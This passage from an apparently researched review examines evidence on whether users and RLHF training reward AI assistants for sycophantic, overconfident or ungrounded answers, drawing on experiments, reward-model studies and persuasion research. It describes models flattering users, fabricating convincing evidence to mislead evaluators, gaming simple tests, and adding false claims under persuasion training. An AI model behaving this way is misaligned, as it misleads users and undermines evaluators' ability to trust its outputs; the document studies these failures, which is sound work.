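Ten cents is a small stake, and people may take more care over a medical decision or a large purchase. However, other evidence suggests that financial incentives don't fully solve the problem. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) that secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors. Neither incentives nor time pressure removed this pattern.

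Yazan and colleagues' experiment was more realistic. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. They could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but for some participants the chatbot chose the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is plausible only if one overlooks the word "single".

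Many people relied on wrong answers even though they could search the web. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some never checked, while others checked every time because they wrongly believed the questions were too hard for a chatbot.

Even a fair amount of checking would create little market pressure against ungrounded answers if people checked good and bad answers equally often. A company would hear from the same suspicious users whatever it did, and trusting users would not react when the sourcing got worse. The suspicious users could still find more errors in a worse product, but only if they were good at checking.

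People may not be able to tell when a fluent, confident answer is wrong. Those who consulted a second AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. These are correlations, and people who consult a second system may differ in other ways. Yazan and colleagues also cite experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. Those participants were searching broadly for evidence about a story, which is harder than opening a cited page to see whether it contains a claim.

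Participants who knew more about how chatbots work were more accurate when their chatbot was wrong. The researchers' votes on scientific answers suggest that knowing the subject may help too. People can use an assistant every day without having either kind of knowledge.

### Warnings and hedges

An assistant can also prompt people to be careful, most simply with a general warning that its answers may contain mistakes. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested such a warning in an experiment with 419 people, using genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of the hallucinated answers but not of the genuine ones, so people must have had some ability to tell them apart that they were not using without the warning.

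Liao and Sundar's results are less encouraging. They gave some participants an icon warning that the information might be incorrect, others a button they had to click to verify it, and others a button they could ignore. The rest had none of these. Only people who clicked a verification button trusted the assistant less; the icon had no such effect. People who chose to click the optional button may have been more doubtful from the start, which is a reason to include a compulsory one as well.

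When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked. That is far more than the 1% in Pew's data, but the conditions were much more favourable. Participants had only one answer to check, it was about health, they believed they were testing the product, and checking took one click. A Google user has to open a web page and find the relevant passage, and may run several searches in an hour. The comparison suggests that the effort of checking is a large part of why people rarely do it, and that companies could reduce that effort.

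Another weakness of a general warning is that it looks the same on every answer, whereas a hedge on a particular claim shows where the problem might be. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. One sounds equally sure every time. The other marks 30 answers as doubtful, and 15 of its 20 errors are among them. A user who checks those 30 answers can catch 15 errors. To catch as many from the first assistant, they would have to check about 75 answers picked at random.

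The hedging assistant is clearly better for someone who checks answers or is willing to leave a question open. Someone who does neither gets the same 20 errors from both assistants, and may find the hedging one less impressive. Hedging should therefore earn trust when people use an assistant long enough to learn that its doubts are well placed. It is more likely to lose trust when they compare two answers to a single question, because they can't tell from one hedge whether an assistant hedges in the right places. Even then the loss may be small, since caveats did not seem to put voters off much on Search Arena.

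People still need to check an AI's answers when it hedges. Kim and colleagues (2024) studied how an AI system's expressions of uncertainty affected people who were answering medical questions and could consult other sources. According to Yazan and colleagues' account of the study, web searches made people less likely to agree blindly with the AI and more likely to be right. But people with access to the AI looked things up less, and overall they still got fewer answers right than people without it.

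## Do users want an assistant that agrees with them?

People can tell whether an answer agrees with them even when they can't tell whether it is correct. Agreeing with users is the best-studied way an answer can please them by departing from the evidence. Suppose a user believes the herbal extract makes people sleep longer and asks an assistant whether the trial confirms this. The trial never measured how long people slept, so an assistant that says yes is both sycophantic and ungrounded.

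An assistant can be sycophantic without making unsupported claims, and most of the experiments below measured only how people react to agreement or approval. The experiments are still relevant because they test whether users reward an assistant for something other than the quality of its evidence.

### What raters preferred

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants were all consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. The researchers then looked for a cause in existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both human raters and reward models also sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The researchers call the share of such choices "non-negligible", so raters may still have chosen the correct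 answer most of the time.

Users are often right, so preferring an answer that agrees with them doesn't always mean preferring flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounted for this by grading answers according to whether the user's claim was valid. It covered three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues analysed and one of votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but in many pairs the two answers were equally validating. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

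This weakens the case that raters teach assistants to flatter. Raters probably preferred some of the seemingly sycophantic answers because the user was already right and the answer was correct. The new analysis still found some pressure towards agreement, which varied with the topic and how the data had been collected.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Preference data can't isolate the effect of agreement, because the answers in a pair usually differ in other ways too. Experiments can vary agreement deliberately. The best-known example is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026.

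They first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being someone the forum had blamed and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

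Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In both the live chats and the first of the imagined disputes, they said they were 13% more likely to use the approving model again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. In the live chats, people who had talked to the approving chatbot also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends.

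A friendlier tone did not change these effects on people's judgment. Telling participants that a reply came from a human did not change them either, although participants rated those replies more highly overall.

How strongly users prefer an approving chatbot depends on what it is compared with. According to the methods section of their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and checked that it approved about as often as commercial models do. They instructed the other to treat those actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compared roughly normal behaviour with constant disapproval.

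Always disapproving of users is not the same as being honest with them. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous disputes in the live chats, so some participants had presumably done nothing wrong and had good reason to rate the disapproving chatbot lower when it criticised them anyway. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where the forum's readers agreed with the disapproving reply and participants still preferred the approving one.

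Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral version hard to build. Without one, the experiments can't show how much people would miss approval if an assistant merely withheld judgment.

### Advice about economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found the opposite in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They recruited 1,510 people in March 2026 and gave each person ten of 30 decision tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money with a stranger or choosing how much to invest in shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to one of two chatbots for about three minutes.

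The baseline chatbot had instructions meant to make it behave like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions plus one to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had a Claude model list the arguments in each conversation. On average, 62% of the baseline chatbot's arguments supported what the participant was already inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

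Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They also chose whether to keep the same chatbot or switch to a different one for a later conversation, knowing the choice would count for one participant in a hundred. Participants chose the same chatbot about 65% of the time overall, and extra sycophancy lowered this by 1.5 percentage points.

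These effects are small, and the one on reuse is only marginally significant. The choice of model had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 beat the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points on usefulness and about 5.6 percentage points on reuse. A company that wants people to come back would therefore gain more from a better model than from small changes in how much it flatters them, at least for decisions like these.

The baseline chatbot also helped people decide, despite favouring their side. On tasks with a correct answer, the average error was 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a conversation with it than without AI. It generally moved people away from their initial leanings, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would strengthen those leanings.

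This is probably because even one-sided advice can contain something the user had overlooked. More sycophancy reduced that benefit. The more sycophantic chatbot left people's choices about as far apart as if they had decided alone. It also made people more certain of their answers and seemed to reduce their errors less than the baseline did, although this last difference was not significant in every analysis.

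In this experiment, sycophancy mostly meant choosing arguments that suited the user. The researchers did not check whether the arguments were true or sourced. Their result is evidence against a growing demand for one-sided advice, but only indirect evidence about unsupported claims.

### Why the results differ

| | Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A real conflict from the participant's life | Ten decisions, many with money at stake |
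| Comparison | Roughly normal approval against constant disapproval | Extra sycophancy against a normal level |
| Chatbots each person used | One | Usually both |
| Effect of the more sycophantic version on ratings | +0.46 for quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | -0.07 for usefulness, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Effect on reuse | +0.61 on a scale from 1 to 7, as a stated intention | -1.5 percentage points, in choices that could count |

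Whether users want agreement probably depends on the topic. Someone who has fallen out with a relative has a reason to want to hear that it wasn't their fault, while someone who will earn a $3 bonus for an accurate estimate has a reason to want to be told if the estimate is wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions closer to people's identity or self-esteem.

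When their participants could choose between discussing the current task with AI and discussing a later one, they were more likely to want help with tasks that had a correct answer than with moral ones. People in real life do ask assistants about their relationships, but many of their other questions are more like the one about the tax bill.

The difference in incentives between the two studies matters less. One asked participants whether they would use a chatbot again, while Conlon and Schwardmann gave them a choice with consequences, which is better evidence. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot lower for usefulness and enjoyment, and those ratings had no consequences. If incentives explained why the studies disagree, the ratings should have favoured sycophancy, as they did in the other study. The incentive was also weak, since a participant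 stood to gain or lose only a few minutes with a preferred chatbot.

The two studies may disagree simply because they tested changes in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people mind an assistant that is much less approving than usual, while Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people want one that is even more sycophantic than usual. People could dislike both changes.

### A preferred level of agreement

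Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation that they like best. A simple formula shows how this would reconcile the two experiments. Let s be an assistant's sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose that users like a level of 6 best:

rating = 5 - 0.03 × (s - 6)²

In this invented example, an ordinary assistant has a sycophancy level of 6 and gets a user rating of 5. A constantly disapproving assistant at level 1 gets 4.25, and an extra-sycophantic one at level 8 gets 4.88. With the same user preferences, an experiment comparing levels 1 and 6 would show that sycophancy raises ratings by 0.75 points, while one comparing levels 6 and 8 would show that it lowers them by 0.12.

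If preferences look like this, making an assistant a little less sycophantic would barely lower its rating. Moving from 6 to 5 lowers it by only 0.03 points. Ratings would also hardly fall if a company made its assistant slightly too sycophantic, so they would be a poor safeguard against mistakes like OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update.

Users could also prefer a level of sycophancy well above an honest one. The baseline chatbot already favoured the user's side, and in about half of cases the models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with people whom others blamed. Users who don't want more sycophancy could therefore still strongly resist having less.

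Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to testing the whole range. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The default version had no special instructions. The "soft" sycophantic version was told to validate users before gently raising concerns, and the "hard" one was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

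The versions differed greatly in how well they resisted pressure. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version was correct 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the hard sycophantic version 8.7%.

The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. Another 198 people had one of the versions give them feedback on two emails. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the default. Ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those of the default.

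This is stronger evidence than Cheng and colleagues' result that users like an assistant less when it is honest. The objective version was instructed to remain respectful and did not have to disapprove of anyone. People still liked it less than an assistant with no special instructions, even on topics less personal than a family quarrel.

The ratings are consistent with ordinary models already being about as sycophantic as users want, but they don't show that approval falls beyond that point. Only about 50 people used each version in each study, too few to detect a drop as small as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found in 10,000 conversations. Approval may instead level off, in which case users would be indifferent to more sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues' earlier finding that people rated more sycophantic conversations higher suggests that some models may still be less sycophantic than users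 prefer, although their study did not vary sycophancy separately from other traits.

Participants in Naveed and Fain's experiments may not have seen the hard sycophantic version make factual errors. It failed the TruthfulQA test when someone pushed it towards a falsehood, but questions about the four-day week have no agreed answer. The experiments don't show whether people would have kept rating it well after noticing a mistake.

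Objectivity brought no clear benefit that users could have noticed. The four groups changed their opinions about equally often, and an AI grader rated their final emails similar in quality. People who talked to the objective version were more likely to become less confident in their opinions. That may be good for someone who was overconfident, but few people would appreciate it.

### Are models becoming more sycophantic?

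If users wanted more and more agreement and companies supplied it, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend by sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, Alibaba and xAI. Each message described one of their 30 tasks and said which way the user was leaning.

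All the models gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the chatbot with the extra instruction. The earliest few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but from 2024 there was only a small upward trend, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if that trend were real and continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the chatbot with the extra instruction.

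This is good evidence that companies are not still competing to make their models more flattering, but weaker evidence that market pressure has no effect. The line would also be flat if companies had adjusted their models until users were satisfied and then stopped. The lower sycophancy of the earliest models fits that explanation, but there were few of them and they differed from later models in many other ways.

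The comparison also covered only each model's first reply to a new user, so a flat trend in those replies could miss changes in later behavior. An assistant may give way later in a conversation, as the default version did under pressure in Naveed and Fain's tests, or adapt to a user over months.

### Agreement can look like objectivity

People who prefer a sycophantic assistant may not think they are choosing flattery. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expect from AI. People who prefer sycophantic answers could sincerely say this if they mistake agreement for truthfulness.

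Some evidence suggests that they do. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes three experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the preprint they mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to it as after talking to the disapproving one.

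A company therefore can't solve the problem just by asking raters to choose the more objective answer rather than the one they prefer. Raters who share the user's opinion may pick the same answer either way. They would need something to check the answer against, such as a source or the other person's account of the quarrel.

Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that preferences may change once people can see the sycophancy, much as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Posts by ChatGPT users offer mixed evidence for this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who found ChatGPT less credible for analysis because it accepted their corrections whether or not the corrections were right. Others valued its support, including one who wrote as a mental health professional and defended its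 affirming approach. These users had all noticed the behaviour and cared enough to write about it, so their posts can't show how many users never notice it.

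## How does a preference for persuasive answers get into a model?

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in a model. Suppose 57% of raters prefer the smooth answer about the herbal extract and 43% prefer the grounded one. An assistant that matched their preferences would give the smooth answer 57% of the time. An assistant trained with standard RLHF might give it about 94% of the time, even if the reward model had learned the raters' preferences perfectly.

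### From votes to answers

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 57% preference means that the reward model scores the preferred answer ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28, higher than the other. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that an assistant that learns only to maximise its score always gives the higher-scoring answer, so a 51% majority is enough to eliminate the answer that the other 49% preferred.

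Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, mainly to stop the assistant from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. Training then maximises

average reward - w × drift

where drift measures how much the model's answer probabilities have changed (technically, their Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model's) and w is the weight of the penalty. This problem has a well-known solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

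starting probability × exp(reward/w)

With only two possible answers, this becomes

new odds = starting odds × exp(gap/w)

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and w is 0.1, the new odds in favour of the smooth answer are exp(0.28/0.1), or about 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. The table shows how the result depends on w and on the starting model.

| Penalty weight w | Smooth answer, if the model started at 50% | Smooth answer, if the model started at 10% |
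|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 97% |

Xiao and colleagues used weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in their experiments. Only a weight of 1 combined with equal starting odds reproduces the raters' split.

A company can also reach the bottom of the table gradually. If it trains repeatedly with the same reward model, starting each round from the previous round's result, each round multiplies the odds by exp(gap/w). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds should have the same effect as a single round with the penalty divided by k. Ten rounds with a weight of 1 would raise the probability of the smooth answer from 50% to 94%. In that paper's experiments, however, repeated rounds produced better answers than a single round with a weaker penalty, so the equivalence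 is only approximate.

The example assumes only two possible answers, a reward model that reproduces the votes exactly, and training that runs until it finds the best solution. A real assistant can give countless answers, its reward model learned from limited data, and developers often stop training early. The 94% is therefore an illustration of the mechanism, not an estimate for any product.

The formula would amplify a preference for grounded answers just as much. If 57% of raters preferred the grounded answer, the same training would make the assistant give it 94% of the time. The result depends mostly on which answer scores higher, and a small majority can decide that. The evidence on what users prefer is mixed, so training could push towards grounded answers on some questions, perhaps simple factual ones, and away from them on others.

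In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

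They also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less likely on the others. Reward models scored correcting the user higher in most cases, but the exceptions are common enough to matter. A model that had gone through RLHF was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

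Shapira and colleagues suspect that models become more sycophantic when trained on votes from people judging answers to their own questions, because someone with a false belief may vote for the answer that agrees with it. They did not test this. If they are right, feedback from a live product, such as the thumbs-up data OpenAI has used, carries a greater risk of sycophancy than the judgments of independent raters.

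### Reward models and doubt

Reward models also tend to give low scores to answers that express uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues found an average score of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with expressions of confidence and -1.86 for statements with hedges. In the human preference data, raters also tended to reject answers with hedges. Expressions of confidence were slightly more common in the answers they rejected than in those they preferred.

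This result suggests that raters wanted assistants to state things plainly, which a grounded answer can do when its source supports the claim. For example, it can say "People who took the extract fell asleep about nine minutes sooner" without hedging. But when the evidence is weak or missing, an honest answer has to express doubt, which puts it at a disadvantage against an invented answer that doesn't.

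This bias can arise without a separate reward model. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express uncertainty, describes a later study that found a bias towards certainty both in a reward model and in an assistant trained directly on preference data.

The problem persists in recent reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They argued that a good reward model should rank four kinds of answer in this order:

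1. correct and direct
2. correct but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct

Researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and compared the scores that five models gave. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to leave out the hedge whether or not it knew the answer. Benchmarks that reward guessing also encourage this.

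These tests measured calibration rather than groundedness, and they used a vague hedge about the assistant's own confidence. A specific caveat such as "The trial did not measure how long they slept" is more informative, and raters may treat it differently. On Search Arena, voters did not seem to mind caveats much.

Fein and colleagues also found a simple way to reduce the bias. They identified the pattern of activity inside a reward model that distinguishes hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the model calculated its score. The corrected models favoured direct answers to questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers to questions they got wrong. Their performance on a general benchmark did not fall significantly. The same method did not work well for sycophancy, which seems to depend on more complicated patterns.

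Developers can also overcorrect. Reward models used to favour long answers, so developers of newer ones chose training data to remove that preference. Several of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise length, and sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A reward model's biases therefore depend on what its developers notice and try to fix, as well as on what raters like.

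### Learning to convince evaluators

The best-known experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to convince people of wrong answers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). It used small models that are now old and gave them two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a computer program.

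The researchers trained two models to answer the questions, one with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other with a reward model built for the task. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in a larger set, because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes per program.

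| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, reward built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

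The models barely improved at the tasks. Evaluators approved the models' work more often because they accepted more wrong answers, even though they earned more for correct judgments and put in at least as much effort as before.

The question task is especially relevant to grounding because the model was supposed to argue from a passage. Models made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but afterwards it was more convincing. In one case, invented statistics on the economic benefits of free access to research persuaded an evaluator who had access to the real passage. Training also made the arguments more consistent, so evaluators could no longer spot a bad one by noticing that it defended first one answer and then the other.

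Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the experiment and raised a serious objection. The reward models weren't given the passages, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The model in training was given such a short extract that about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. Because this model usually lacked the information to answer correctly and wasn't rewarded for doing so, training could only make it more persuasive.

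Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training in a run that used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Another run kept the newer model but cut the passages again, and accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the source clearly mattered a great deal.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's defence was that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in working out which argument was right. They reran only the question task with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human evaluation, so the programming result still stands. However, they found that the training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

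The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that RLHF normally makes models misleading, and better evidence of what happens when rewards are given without access to the source. A hired rater with the source open can reward an accurate answer, but a user who rates an answer without opening its links is in much the same position as the original reward models. Pew's data suggest that most users of AI Overviews don't open the links. Training on preference data from ordinary use could therefore teach an assistant to sound well sourced, even if the same method would make it more accurate with better-informed raters.

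### Training models to win

The raters in these experiments were supposed to judge quality, but customers and voters can choose on any basis, and companies that use AI to write to these people may care only about what they choose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people, who chose between pairs of messages.

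In one method, the researchers trained the models on the messages most of the audience chose. In the other, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what audience members would think of each message. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after training |
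|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Each message had a source, so these claims are similar to those in an ungrounded answer. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

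The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is a relative increase, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

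False claims can't explain most of the gains either. Text feedback raised the share of misleading sales pitches from Llama by 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional misleading pitch had raised the chance of winning from 50% to 100%, they would account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point rise in win rate. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives at most 1.6 of the 7.5 points. A company could therefore probably penalise false claims and keep most of the gains.

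But it would need a reason to do so. The false claims were a by-product that the audience did not penalize, and a company looking only at sales would not have noticed them.

A simulated audience may be especially poor at penalising false claims. The buyers simulated by GPT-4o-mini never received a watch case made of the wrong material, and they could not return one or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. When they described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misleading sales claims still increased, but disinformation in the election task did not rise on average. They also tested the trained Llama model's sales pitches on real people, who preferred them to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms the gain in persuasiveness but doesn't show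 how buyers would react once they had the product.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, most of which tried to change their minds on a political issue. The researchers measured people's opinions before and after, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

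One method Hackenburg and colleagues tested resembles what a company could do with data on its users. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the assistant produced at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3. With the leading commercial models of the time, it added only about 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8, possibly because their replies varied less.

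Choosing among many replies can make a rare fault common. Suppose an assistant generates 12 replies and sends the one with the highest score. If one reply in ten contains an invented fact, and such replies always score highest, the assistant would send one whenever at least one of the 12 contains an invented fact. The chance of that is 1 - 0.9^12, or 72%, without any change to the underlying model.

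Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked better than any other persuasion strategy they tried. Perhaps a model that gives as many facts as possible runs out of accurate ones. If so, it may make false claims just because it makes so many claims, and the false ones need not be more persuasive than the true ones. The effect could be much smaller when an assistant answers an ordinary question, because it hasn't been told to change anyone's mind. Still, voters on Search Arena and the participants in Kirk and colleagues' study also preferred longer answers, and every added claim is another chance to go beyond the source.

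### Training for warmth

Training can also reduce accuracy when nobody rewards persuasion or falsehood. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote assistants' replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate these replies, then tested the models on factual and medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

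The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The difference grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and it was also larger when users said they were sad. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, all but the smallest warm model did about as well as before, so these models had not simply become less capable. A company that relied on those tests might miss the problem.

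To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warmth therefore seems to have been the cause, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn both habits together from human text.

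This experiment used imitation rather than RLHF. Its questions came without sources, so it shows a loss of accuracy rather than groundedness. With this result, the selection argument no longer has to assume that users prefer wrong answers. A company may end up supplying wrong answers just because users like a friendly tone and the company trains for it without checking what else changes.

### What limits the effect

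Companies can reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for choosing the right answer or passing every test, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less. But approval rose only slightly, and in one task it fell. The question-answering model learned to choose the right answer but not to explain it convincingly, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A company that used human approval to choose between the two kinds of training would pick the one that produced the more misleading model.

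A reward for groundedness can reverse the result of the earlier example, where the smooth answer leads the grounded one by 0.28. If a checker compares each answer with its source and subtracts 0.5 from the score of any answer with unsupported claims, the smooth answer trails by 0.22. With w at 0.1, the amplification then favours the grounded answer, and the smooth answer's share falls from 94% to about 10%.

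This depends heavily on which smooth answers the checker misses. Suppose it catches 80% of them. If its misses are random, the average deduction is 0.4 and the smooth answer's share is still only about 23%. But if it always misses the same kind of invention, such as a claim that slightly overstates the source, those answers keep their full lead. In a model that starts with 50% grounded answers, 40% smooth answers that the checker catches and 10% smooth answers that it always misses, training raises the last group to about 75%. Increasing the deduction would not help, because the checker never applies it to these answers.

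The programming task shows a similar problem. Programs are easy to test, but the reward used only the two simplest tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Even a task that can be checked thoroughly can still have this problem if the reward uses only part of the check. A summary of one short document is fairly easy to check, but much of what people ask assistants for, such as advice or an overview of a debate, has no complete set of tests.

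Expert raters can also help, even as a minority. Suppose ordinary users choose the smooth answer 57% of the time and experts only 30% of the time. If experts cast a tenth of the votes, the smooth answer gets 54.3% of all votes, and with w at 0.1 the trained model gives it about 85% of the time. Once experts cast more than about 26% of the votes, the grounded answer gets most of the votes and training starts to favour it.

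The 30% figure is invented, and experts would need enough time to reach it. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant experience, could run the code and had ten minutes for each program, but they still misjudged 45.7% of the programs the model wrote after RLHF.

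## What did search engines learn from measuring user satisfaction?

Search companies had to decide which user signals to trust long before AI companies did. They have tested changes on millions of people, and a few of those tests made the product worse, by accident or on purpose. Those few are some of the best evidence on whether users punish a company for lower quality, although they concern how relevant or complete search results were, not how well sources supported an answer.

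### Bing's faulty experiment

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Microsoft's Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Among those users, distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. If they had judged the test by those goals, they would have concluded that the bug improved Bing.

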